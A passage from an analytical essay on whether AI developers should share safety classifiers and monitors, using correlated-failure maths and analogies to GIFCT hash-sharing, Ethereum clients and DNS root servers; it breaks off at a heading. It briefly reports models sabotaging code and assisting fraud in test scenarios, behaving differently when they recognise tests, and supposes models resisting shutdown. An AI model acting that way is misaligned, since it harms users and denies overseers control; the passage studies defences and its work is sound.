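Classifiers also block people they should not. If every developer uses the same classifier, a vaccine researcher wrongly refused at one company will be refused at all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies cases in which every system fails the same person. Its "component-sharing hypothesis" is that this happens more often when systems share parts, such as training data or an underlying model.

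A measure of whether systems fail the same people should not simply reward accurate systems. One such measure divides the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are unrelated, all three should fail 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 1%, the ratio is 10.

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained separate models on German credit records and American census records to predict different things about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other, each had its own sample from the same source. The models with a common sample generally failed the same people more often, though this difference shrank as the samples grew. The average error rates were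 almost identical, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. In one test, models had to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Bommasani and colleagues trained some models from scratch and built others on CLIP, a general image model, by either training a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model ("probing") or adjusting all of its weights ("fine-tuning"). The models trained from scratch failed together the most, even though they had the least in common. The researchers suspect that these models had picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only ones they were trained on, and that CLIP's broader training protected the others from this.

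Among the models that shared a base, probing produced more uniform failures than fine-tuning on both images and text. But on text, a lighter method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged produced failures about as uniform as those from full fine-tuning. The number of weights that two systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how similar their mistakes will be.

These models were small by today's standards, and researchers would need to test directly whether current AI models make the same mistakes. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning a shared classifier on a company's own data might do more to change what it misses than rewriting its policy would. They also suggest that developers who all train on the same public safety data can acquire the same blind spots even if they share no tools. The public data trust proposed in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* could have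 this side effect.

### Who corrects a shared mistake

Social media companies have shared a safety tool for more than a decade. It relies on hashes, which are numbers computed from a file that let a computer recognise copies but cannot be used to rebuild the original. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which computes hashes of child sexual abuse images. Nonprofits maintain databases of these hashes, and platforms check new uploads against them. In 2016 the platforms announced a similar database for terrorist material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit of technology companies, now runs it.

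GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members share hashes. When a member finds, say, a video of an attack that fits GIFCT's agreed categories, it computes the video's hash and adds it to the database. If someone uploads the video to another member's platform, that platform finds the match, flags the upload for a person to review, and then decides what to do under its own rules. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing about 408,000 distinct items.

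Members can also remove hashes after rechecking an entry, after another member leaves feedback on it, when extremists start or stop using the material, or when they no longer hold the original file. GIFCT's list of reasons does not include a user's successful appeal. By the end of 2025, about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it in agreement. This might mean that the database contains few mistakes, or that members rarely look for them.

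A mistake in such a database can have far-reaching effects. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek gives an example in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, wrongly added the cover of a Scorpions album to its database of child abuse images. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users lost the ability to edit any page on Wikipedia.

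Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels" when platforms work together to remove material without adequate oversight. She objects that joint action makes it harder for outsiders to tell who made a decision and to challenge it, and that companies gain an air of legitimacy simply by cooperating. She also argues that large platforms end up setting the rules for small ones, and that when many platforms remove the same thing, the public may think each reached that view independently, when in fact one company decided and the others copied it.

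She worries more about terrorist material than about child abuse images, because people disagree about what counts as terrorist material. Journalists and human rights groups have good reasons to publish footage of atrocities, and "glorification" of terrorism is a notoriously vague idea. "Glorification" is also the label GIFCT's members use most, making up about three quarters of the labels that describe the type of behaviour in an item. In July 2020, civil society organisations made similar complaints about secrecy and the database's growing scope in a letter published by the digital rights group CDT (2020).

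The operators' main reply is that the database doesn't remove anything. A match only alerts a platform, which then decides for itself what to do. GIFCT has also set common criteria for what belongs in the database, publishes figures on its contents and invites feedback from members. It asked outside researchers how to improve accuracy and transparency, and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out their recommendations during 2025.

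This reply applies better to large platforms than to small ones. Douek had already pointed out that few small companies have the time to check each match, so they will tend to follow the database. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among experts and companies, raises the same concern. But one participant thought that refusing to use such databases probably poses greater risks to human rights than using them, especially where children are concerned.

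Douek doesn't want to abolish them either. She describes JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one Polish man ran alone and that supporters of Islamic State had begun to use. He could not moderate Arabic and might have had to ban it. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. She proposes independent oversight and a central appeals process, so that when a user wins a challenge on one platform, the entry is corrected for all of them.

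AI developers are beginning to join these arrangements. Anthropic became a member of GIFCT in 2025, though GIFCT does not list it among the companies connected to the database. X, a founding member, left the same year to focus on its own safety work. A shared safety classifier would raise the same questions about power, and its mistakes would be harder to correct. Anyone who finds a wrong hash can point to it, and a member can delete that entry. With a classifier, a company can write an exception into the policy, but fixing the underlying error requires retraining the model, which may create new errors elsewhere.

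### Finding out what works

Diversity also lets companies learn from one another. Douek observes that platforms could have competed to develop the best technology for removing terrorist material, but chose to cooperate on a single system, so nobody knows what competition would have produced. AI developers are at an earlier stage, and Dung and Mai's table illustrates how little anyone knows about which techniques will last. If every developer settles on one kind of monitor, it will be hard to tell whether attacks seem rare because the monitor works or because it misses them. If two developers use different kinds and one finds attacks that the other doesn't, both can learn from the difference.

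Dung and Mai add that developers should keep some techniques in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for instance, a developer would want another training method ready. Switching to a method that someone has worked on for years is much easier than inventing one during an emergency.

This argument also depends on companies sharing their results and measuring the right thing. If they hide their results, each company may learn only from its own experiment. Douek criticises GIFCT's early reports for counting the hashes in the database, which rewards members for adding entries rather than for getting them right. Similarly, a monitor that raises many alarms may simply be a bad monitor. Once a method has clearly proved better, keeping inferior ones for variety has a downside, but attackers adapt, and this year's best method may not be the best next year.

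### Whether diversity excuses weak tools

A company could use these arguments to defend a poor classifier by saying that it at least differs from others, even if it misses a lot.

Diversity justifies choosing a less accurate filter only up to a point. In the earlier example, the developer did well to buy a filter that missed 30% of dangerous requests, because its misses were unrelated to the first filter's. If it had missed more than 50%, the similar but more accurate filter would have been the better choice. A company that makes this argument also has to show that its tool fails on different requests, and a different name, supplier or policy is not evidence of that.

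Extra layers also block more harmless requests. If any layer can block a request, four layers that each wrongly block 1 harmless request in 100 will together block nearly 4 in 100, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. So the independence that helps the layers catch attackers also inconveniences more ordinary users. A company may respond by loosening every layer, and lose much of the added protection.

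The argument that diversity excuses a mediocre filter is weakest when the diversity is between companies. A mediocre filter can still add protection to a stack that already has good ones, but a company that relies on a mediocre filter alone becomes the weakest link in Varian's sense. Supporters of diversity can therefore accept a minimum performance standard for every developer, as long as each can choose how to meet it.

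## The case for common standards with separate tools

Supporters of the third position want every developer to meet the same minimum standard in its own way. Developers would share test sets, incident reports, outside evaluators and written specifications of what a safeguard must do. Each would build its own classifiers and monitors, so that a flaw in one company's code or model weights does not spread to the others.

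Felstead favours joint tests, incident sharing and open technical standards, and thinks companies could cooperate in these ways and still offer different products. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Developers could meet such thresholds with different tools.

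Another possible compromise is for every developer to install the same set of layers, chosen because they work differently from each other. This gives diversity within each stack but none across developers. Common standards alone could lead to stacks that differ between developers but are each made of similar layers, so the standards would have to cover how much the layers in a stack differ as well as how well they perform.

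### Ethereum's separately written clients

Ethereum, a network that records payments and contracts and has its own currency, ether (ETH), already works this way. Participants called validators deposit ETH and vote on which new blocks of transactions are valid. They run programs called clients, which several teams have written independently from one public specification. A consensus client handles the voting, and an execution client processes the transactions.

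A block becomes final when validators with more than two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. The effect of a faulty client therefore depends on how many validators use it:

| Share of validators using the faulty client | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | The other validators keep finalising correct blocks |
| Between one third and two thirds | Neither side has enough votes, so no new blocks become final for a time |
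| More than two thirds | The faulty client can make an invalid chain final |

*Run the majority client at your own peril* (Feist, 2022) gives the example of a bug that lets an attacker create ETH from nothing. If only a minority of validators have the bug, the rest ignore the attacker's block. If more than two thirds have it, the invalid block can become final, and fixing the bug does not undo the damage. Ethereum takes part of the deposit of any validator that votes for two conflicting chains, so those who finalised the wrong chain can't simply switch to the right one. As eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains, their only reasonable choice would be to stop validating and leave, probably incurring large penalties while they queued to exit.

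On 4 December 2025, a fault in Prysm, a minority consensus client, overloaded nearly all the computers running it. They were rebuilding old states of the chain to check votes that referred to an old block. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, written by Prysm's developers, reports that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours, and that validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. Participation fell to 75%, which was still enough to finalise blocks, and users noticed little. The developers had put the faulty code on test networks a month earlier, but nothing there triggered the bug.

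A similar fault in May 2023 cost validators less but affected more of the network. Prysm ran on about 33% of the network, but participation fell to 40% one day and below 31% the next because other clients, including Teku, had the same weakness. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes the first time and an hour the second. Another client, Lighthouse, discarded the votes that caused the trouble and kept working. Prysm's developers concluded that Lighthouse's design was better for those conditions but could have made things worse if the network had split into rival chains. Nobody could have predicted which design would be needed, so it helped to have both.

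Ethereum's main network has never finalised an invalid block. The nearest case happened on Holesky, a test network, after an upgrade on 24 February 2025. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, the teams behind three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had not set the correct address for validators' deposits, which differs between networks. These three clients accepted an invalid block, while Erigon and Reth worked correctly (EthStaker, *Holesky invalid block*, 2025). Developers found the cause within an hour (Seri-Levi describes the search in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*), but most validators had already voted for the wrong chain. Recovery took about three weeks. If validators had been spread evenly over the five clients, those running the faulty ones would have had 60% of the votes, too few to make the wrong chain final.

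*Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes a remedy that resembles giving every developer the same varied set of layers. Several operators running different clients jointly control one validator, which stops voting if too few of them agree. The protection depends on which clients they choose. A validator that needed agreement from three of four operators, running Geth, Nethermind, Besu and Reth, would still have voted for Holesky's invalid chain because three of those clients had the same fault.

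### The internet's root name servers

Twelve organisations run the root name servers, which are the starting point for turning names such as example.org into network addresses. In the early 2000s most of the servers used the program BIND, and engineers worried that one bug could affect them all. *DNS Root Server System history* (Sheng, 2016) recounts that RIPE NCC, which runs the K-root server, therefore worked with NLnet Labs on a new program, NSD. RIPE NCC switched K-root to NSD in February 2003 and stressed that the new program had no design in common with BIND.

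The operators now use four programs in total, according to their *2026 External Diversity Report* (Root Server Operators, 2026). Each chooses its own, and B-Root (2021) went further by running two on its own servers. *Root server system technical diversity report published* (Wessels, 2025) notes that the operators' common rules call for periodic reports on this diversity. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for their oversight layers. Their reports would need more detail, because the operators list the programs in use without saying how many servers run each, so outsiders can't tell whether one still dominates.

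It is hard to know how many failures this diversity has prevented. One example comes from Afilias, a company that ran domains such as .info but was not a root operator. In July 2009 BIND's maintainers announced a flaw that let an attacker crash a server with one specially made message. Afilias ran a second program alongside BIND, so it could take BIND out of service while repairing it. The company says its 15 million domain names stayed accessible throughout, though the source is its own publicity, *Afilias Secures Millions of Internet Domains from BIND 9 Vulnerability*, on CircleID.

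Weimer (2014), in *knot-dns*, objects that an operator who runs several programs gets all of their bugs, not just the ones they share. This is true, and it matters more when a single failure is enough to do harm, for example if a bug lets an intruder in, than when another server can answer in place of one that has crashed.

When one developer's monitor misses AI misuse, other developers' monitors often can't catch it. Ethereum's validators all check the same blocks, so those running correct clients can outvote those running a faulty one, but Anthropic's monitor never checks the requests that OpenAI's monitor misses. Other developers can instead offer outside testing and warnings.

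### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) and Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describe the results:

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
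| **Subjects** | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past safeguards), false statements, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, deception, self-preservation |
| **Main findings** | Very good at following the developer's instructions over the user's; scored below o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks; refused up to 70% of questions in tests for false statements | o3 behaved best; the other three were more willing to help with misuse, including drug synthesis and biological weapons |

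The exercise is only weak evidence that outsiders catch what insiders miss. OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic also tested some unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing, but OpenAI took those results mainly as confirmation that its models behave well outside the areas it tests most. According to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's findings had helped it understand its models' limitations and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its own tools. In these statements, neither company identified a flaw it had not known about, though a company has little reason to announce that a rival found something it had missed.

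The exercise was better evidence that two sets of tests can check each other. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than ordinary chat models, and their agreement makes the finding more credible. However, both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models for the tests, so the results apply more to the models than to the classifiers and monitors around them.

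Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. Each would have had access only to the other's released models and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a report from the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻. They reached the contract stage and then dropped the plan for unknown reasons. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. If the tested company releases a model after a written warning, the warning could be used against it in court.

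Researchers can test released models without any such contract. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, reported frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. Testing before release needs the developer's cooperation, and a developer may admit professional evaluators more readily than a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about their methods and independence. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies have also sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, because they fear losing trade secrets. An evaluator that can't publish its findings may still help the company that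 hired it, but other developers won't learn from them.

### Shared specifications and tests as common causes

Critics of the third position point out that a shared specification can put the same mistake into every tool. Such faults have appeared in experiments with separately written programs and in Ethereum. On 5 March 2025, Ethereum's Sepolia test network installed the upgrade that had broken Holesky, another test network. Clients built to the specification could handle only deposit records from the deposit contract, but Sepolia's contract also recorded a token transfer with each deposit. Many execution clients then failed to put transactions into their blocks (van der Wijden, 2025, *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*). Developers identified the cause within minutes and restored normal service in under seven hours (Beiko, 2025, *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*).

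Shared tests can have gaps too. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* describes a misleading sentence in a shared specification about a rare case in a cryptographic calculation. Ethereum's common tests covered this case for one type of curve but not another, and the error got into the Nethermind client where the test was missing. Developers shipped a fix in one client within 70 minutes of confirming the problem. The shared specification had spread the error, but it also let developers correct it at its source. They later removed the misleading sentence and added tests for all clients.

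AI safety specifications are much vaguer than Ethereum's. Anthropic describes a study that used over 300,000 scenarios to make models choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and the study exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the specification it examined. A common specification for AI safeguards would probably have similar gaps. Separate tools could help find them, because developers who interpret an unclear rule differently will get different results on the same case. If they all used one tool, they would get the same answer and might not notice the problem.

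Developers will also tune their models and safeguards to any test that affects whether they can release a product. Their scores can then rise without much improvement on attacks outside the test, and their tools may become more alike. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI used an automatic grader for one set of jailbreak tests, and the grader sometimes marked a careful refusal as a failure while passing a blunt one. This happened more often to the Claude models, and OpenAI attributed most of their apparent disadvantage on that test to grading errors. If every developer had to pass the same grader, they would all have a reason to make their models refuse bluntly.

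A test can also favour the models it was not designed for. In one test, OpenAI tried attacks on Claude that people had found by working with particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, but attacks designed for Claude might have given a different result. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected alignment results.

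Supporters reply that the common tests should be a minimum, and that evaluators should keep some tests secret and replace them often. Each developer could also keep private tests and run them on other companies' models, so that nobody could prepare for all of them. This would work better than one public test set, but only if the testers use different methods. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI certified only evaluators who shared the same secret tests, the gaps in those tests would still affect everyone.

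### Who could afford to build separately

The largest developers can afford their own tools. Anthropic's revenue is running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Suppose a separate set of classifiers and monitors costs $500 million a year to build and maintain. That would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue and 0.7% of OpenAI's, but ten times the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Sharing would save only part of the cost of safeguards, because a company still has to pay for the computing power to run a borrowed classifier.

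Staffing may be the bigger problem. If few researchers can build a good monitor and they are split across six projects, some of the six monitors may be worse than one they would have built together.

Keeping tools separate doesn't require every company to build its own. The twelve root server operators use four programs between them, and five teams write the execution clients for all of Ethereum. AI developers could support three or four independent classifiers, and small companies could choose among them. Someone would have to track how many companies chose each one. After the Prysm fault of December 2025, Offchain Labs warned that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of Ethereum's network, close to the two-thirds share at which a bug in one client could finalize an invalid chain.

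## How correlated failure changes the odds of disaster

The choice between common and separate safety tools depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, it helps if failures coincide, because fewer years will then have any failure, but if a disaster takes several at once, spreading them out over time is safer. Ethereum's developers know what share of their network has to fail before a bug does lasting damage, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

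### Five developers

Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of a serious safeguard failure in a given year (an invented figure). If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one fails is 41%. The chance that exactly j of them fail is

C(5, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5−j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j developers out of five. For three, four and five failures this gives 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, so the chance of at least three is 0.86%.

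Now suppose all five developers share one stack, which also has a 10% chance of failing and fails either everywhere or nowhere. Every figure is then 10%. A compromise would be three stacks, two used by two developers each and the third by one.

| Developers that fail in the same year | Five separate stacks | Three stacks | One common stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 27% | 10% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 19% | 10% |
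| At least three | 0.86% | 2.8% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected number of failures is the same in all three cases, so sharing only changes how the failures are grouped. If two failures are enough for a disaster, the compromise of two shared stacks is the worst of the three arrangements, because either stack can produce two failures by itself.

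### How good the common stack has to be

A common stack is unlikely to fail exactly as often as the separate ones. It might fail less often because the best people built it, or more often because every attacker is working on it. If it fails with probability q, it causes the disaster with probability q, however many failures the disaster needs. The table's disaster probabilities for separate stacks are therefore also the break-even values of q.

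If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, a common stack is the better choice as long as it fails in less than 41% of years, about four times the failure rate of each separate stack. If a disaster takes two failures, the limit falls to 8.1%, slightly below the rate of each separate stack. If it takes three, the limit is 0.86%, about a twelfth of each separate stack's rate. If it takes five, the common stack must fail less than one ten-thousandth as often as each separate stack, and pooling expertise is very unlikely to achieve that.

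Some harms add up, so that five failures are five times as bad as one. Correlation then doesn't change the average harm, and the common stack does better than separate stacks if it fails in less than 10% of years. But if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that two are four times as bad as one, the average is 0.7 units a year with separate stacks and 2.5 with the common one. The common stack would then have to fail in less than 2.8% of years to do less harm on average.

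### Which harms need how many failures

Someone seeking help to make a pathogen needs only one developer with weak safeguards, so a good common stack protects better against this threat, even if it is less reliable than the average separate stack. The 41% limit is somewhat too high, however, because it is based on random failures, and attackers would work harder to break a stack that all five developers use.

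Outages are the opposite case, and separate stacks protect against them far better. Suppose someone finds a flaw so serious that any developer with it has to suspend its models. Customers of a single suspended developer can switch to another, but if all five suspend their models on the same day, hospitals and businesses that rely on AI have no replacement, even if they signed contracts with two suppliers.

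The hardest case to classify is a flaw that lets many models misbehave at once. If one developer's models begin to sabotage code, other developers' models can help find and repair the damage. If the same thing happens at three developers, fewer trustworthy models are left to help. On this view, the threshold is above one, and separate monitors are safer. But if a single model is capable enough to do irreversible harm alone, the threshold is one, as with the pathogen. Disagreements about common monitors may therefore come from disagreements about how much damage one misbehaving model could do.

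A developer can decide separately for each layer of its stack whether to use a shared tool or its own. For example, it could use a common classifier for biological misuse and build its own monitor for its agents.

### Two layers in one stack

Layers within a single developer's stack are always the "all fail" case, so correlation between them always makes things worse. For two layers the chance that both miss is

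P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate miss rates and r is the correlation between their misses. The product p₁p₂ is what independence would give, and the rest is the extra overlap. If both layers miss 10% of dangerous requests, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09r. Independent layers both miss 1%, while layers with a correlation of 0.5 both miss 5.5%.

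Improving each layer doesn't remove the problem of correlated failure. If two independent layers each cut their miss rate from 10% to 1%, the chance that both miss falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only elevenfold, from 5.5% to about 0.5%. The correlation matters more as misses become rarer, until the chance that both miss is roughly the correlation times the miss rate of either layer.

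The correlation can mislead when the two miss rates differ, because it then can't reach 1. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the maximum is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For the earlier pair of filters, which missed 10% and 5% of cases, the correlation is only 0.69 even though the first filter missed everything the second did.

The correlation between two layers' failures can also be negative, which makes shared misses rarer than they would be if the layers failed independently. At r = −0.11, two layers that each miss 10% of requests never miss the same one. A developer might get closer to this by training the second classifier on the requests that the first one misses.

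Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often tools that check an AI agent's actions before they happen miss the same ones. The test used 560 actions that should be blocked. Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions), a correlation of about 0.43. When Yang paired one of these judges with 174 fixed rules that search for text patterns, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

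Yang also calculates how many independent layers each pair is equivalent to, by dividing the logarithm of the pair's joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two layers' miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to 1.32 independent layers, and the judge and the rules to 2.06.

A layer can perform poorly even if its failures have a low correlation with those of other layers. On one set of actions, involving subjects the rules weren't written for, such as cloud services, the rules missed 52.9%. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, if referring an action to a human counts as a miss. But the new rules didn't improve stacks that already had three judges, which still let through all the dangerous actions they had missed before. A developer that looked only at the rules' own miss rate would have thought the stacks had improved.

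The near-independence of rules and judges is encouraging but uncertain. Yang detected no correlation between them but had too little data to rule one out. Nobody was trying to evade the tools, either, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

### The beta-factor model

The formula for two layers gets complicated with three or more, because each pair can have a different correlation and all of them can also fail together. Engineers in nuclear safety often use a simpler approach, the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once, such as a maintenance mistake repeated on every pump. The rest, 1 − β, happen independently. If each component fails with probability q, the chance that all n fail is approximately

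βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If three backup pumps each fail 1 time in 100 when needed, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. If 5% of each pump's failures instead come from a common cause that disables all three, they fail together about 1 time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause, which extra pumps don't prevent.

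The same happens with oversight layers. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects every layer:

| Number of layers | Requests that get past all of them, if independent | The same, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

After the third layer, more layers of the same kind add almost no protection, but halving β would halve the number of requests that get through. A developer in this position should look for what its layers have in common, such as the same underlying model or the same training data.

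Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. When systems are each unlikely to fail separately, a small chance of a common cause can account for most of the risk that they fail together. The collider's ATLAS experiment has one system to run its detector and a separate one that can shut equipment down independently. An AI developer could similarly keep its monitor off the computers and accounts that its agents use.

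β is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers can study past failures of pumps and valves, but AI developers have few records of failed safeguards, and attacks change quickly. Some common causes will also be ones nobody anticipated. In 2008 an electrical fault at the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, and Sakharov notes that the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

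A β of about 46% would reproduce the overlap between the two judges in Yang's data. This value doesn't explain the overlap, because a flaw the judges share and requests that are hard for any judge would produce the same figures.

Suppose the five developers build separate stacks that all depend on one shared component, which fails in 2% of years and brings down every stack when it does. Each developer's total chance of failure is still 10%. The chance that at least one fails drops only from 41% to 36%, while the chance that at least three fail rises from 0.86% to 2.5%. The chance that all five fail rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50.

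Even developers that share nothing can fail together if a change affects all of them. Suppose that in half of all years attackers have a new method that gives each developer a 20% chance of failure, and in the other half no developer fails. Each developer's average chance of failure is still 10% a year, and within any given year the five developers fail independently. But the chance that at least three fail in the same year is 2.9%, more than three times the figure in the first table. Using separate tools does not solve this problem, but warnings between companies might.

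Dung and Mai conclude that developers should release potentially dangerous systems more cautiously if the failures of safety techniques turn out to be highly correlated, because the risk of catastrophe would then be higher than the techniques' separate records suggest.

### What holds without knowing the correlation

Developers will rarely know r or β, but a theorem from the 1960s gives the direction of the effect without them. Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined a kind of positive dependence called association in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), a report for Boeing. They published the general theory in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

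Let T₁ to Tₙ describe the components, with 1 for working and 0 for failed. They are associated if

Cov[f(T₁, …, Tₙ), g(T₁, …, Tₙ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never go down when a component goes from failed to working. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For example, f could be 1 if Google's safeguards hold, and g could be 1 if at least three of the other four developers' safeguards hold. Association means that good news about one is never bad news about the other.

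Two inequalities follow for associated components:

- P(all work) ≥ P(1 works) × P(2 works) × … × P(n works)
- P(all fail) ≥ P(1 fails) × P(2 fails) × … × P(n fails)

When failures are positively associated, a system that needs every part to work is at least as reliable as it would be if the parts failed independently, but a system that fails only when every part fails is at most as reliable. If five developers each have a 10% chance of failing, then under any positive association the chance that at least one fails is at most 41%, and the chance that all five fail is at least 0.001%.

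For disasters that take two, three or four failures, these two inequalities don't show whether correlation raises or lowers the odds. Esary and colleagues instead give an upper limit on the chance of disaster, based on "minimal cuts", the smallest sets of components whose joint failure brings down the system. If a disaster takes failures at three of the five developers, there are ten minimal cuts, one for each group of three. Each group has some chance of not failing together, and the chance of avoiding disaster is at least the product of those ten chances. If each group fails together in 0.1% of years, the chance of disaster in a year is at most about 1%. If correlation raises that 0.1% to 0.3%, the limit rises to about 3%. Somebody would still have to estimate how often three developers fail together, but wouldn't need a full account of how all five developers' failures are related.

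The theorem does not apply when one component's success makes another's failure more likely. If criminals blocked by one AI company move on to the next, good safeguards at the first increase attacks on the second. The chance of at least one failure could then exceed 41%, which is another reason to bring the weakest developer up to a minimum standard.

### The regulator's dilemma

Companies can also become alike without anyone deliberately choosing a common stack, because each does what is sensible for itself. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this in banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over many assets. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, their holdings become similar, and the same losses can ruin them all.

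An example simpler than their model, with two banks and two assets, shows the trade-off. Each year, each asset independently has a 90% chance of no loss, an 8% chance of losing 6% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 20%. A bank fails if it loses more than 5% of its money.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
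| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Diversifying more than halves each bank's chance of failure, because the bank can now survive a 6% loss on one asset. But the banks always fail together, and the chance of a double failure is more than four times as high. The regulator should be happy for both banks to diversify unless a double failure is more than five times as bad as a single one. In that case, it should prefer them to stay different, although each bank would look riskier on its own.

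A regulator that required all AI developers to follow one best practice could face the same problem. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failure, and the required stack cuts that to 5% but makes them all fail together. The chance of at least one failure falls from 41% to 5%, a great improvement against someone who needs only one weak developer. But the chance of at least three failures rises from 0.86% to 5%. Inspecting the developers one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each of them would have become safer.

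The dilemma is less severe when there are more good options. With four assets, each bank could hold a different pair. Each would still have a 4.6% chance of failing, but both would fail in only 0.2% of years. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer to have several layers that work differently, and ask developers not to all choose the same combination.

To do that, the regulator has to know which models, data and suppliers each company's safeguards depend on. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own outside auditor, and the reported terms don't assign anyone to compare the companies' stacks.

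## Whether separately written programs fail independently

The chance that at least three of five separate stacks fail in a year is 0.86% only if separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Software engineers have debated that assumption since the 1970s, and they have tested it on programs whose failures are much easier to count than those of a safety stack.

### The idea of N-version programming

A spare computer protects against a broken chip but not against a programming error, because two copies of one program make the same mistake on the same input. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams each write their own version of a program from one specification, without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and accepts the answer that most versions give.

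How much voting helps depends on how often two versions fail on the same input. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, each pair fails together on one input in a million. Three versions make three pairs, so the vote goes wrong on about three inputs in a million.

Some supporters expected voting to work so well that each version would need less testing. One suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs where lives depended on them. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps on the wings of its A310, and the Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

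### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

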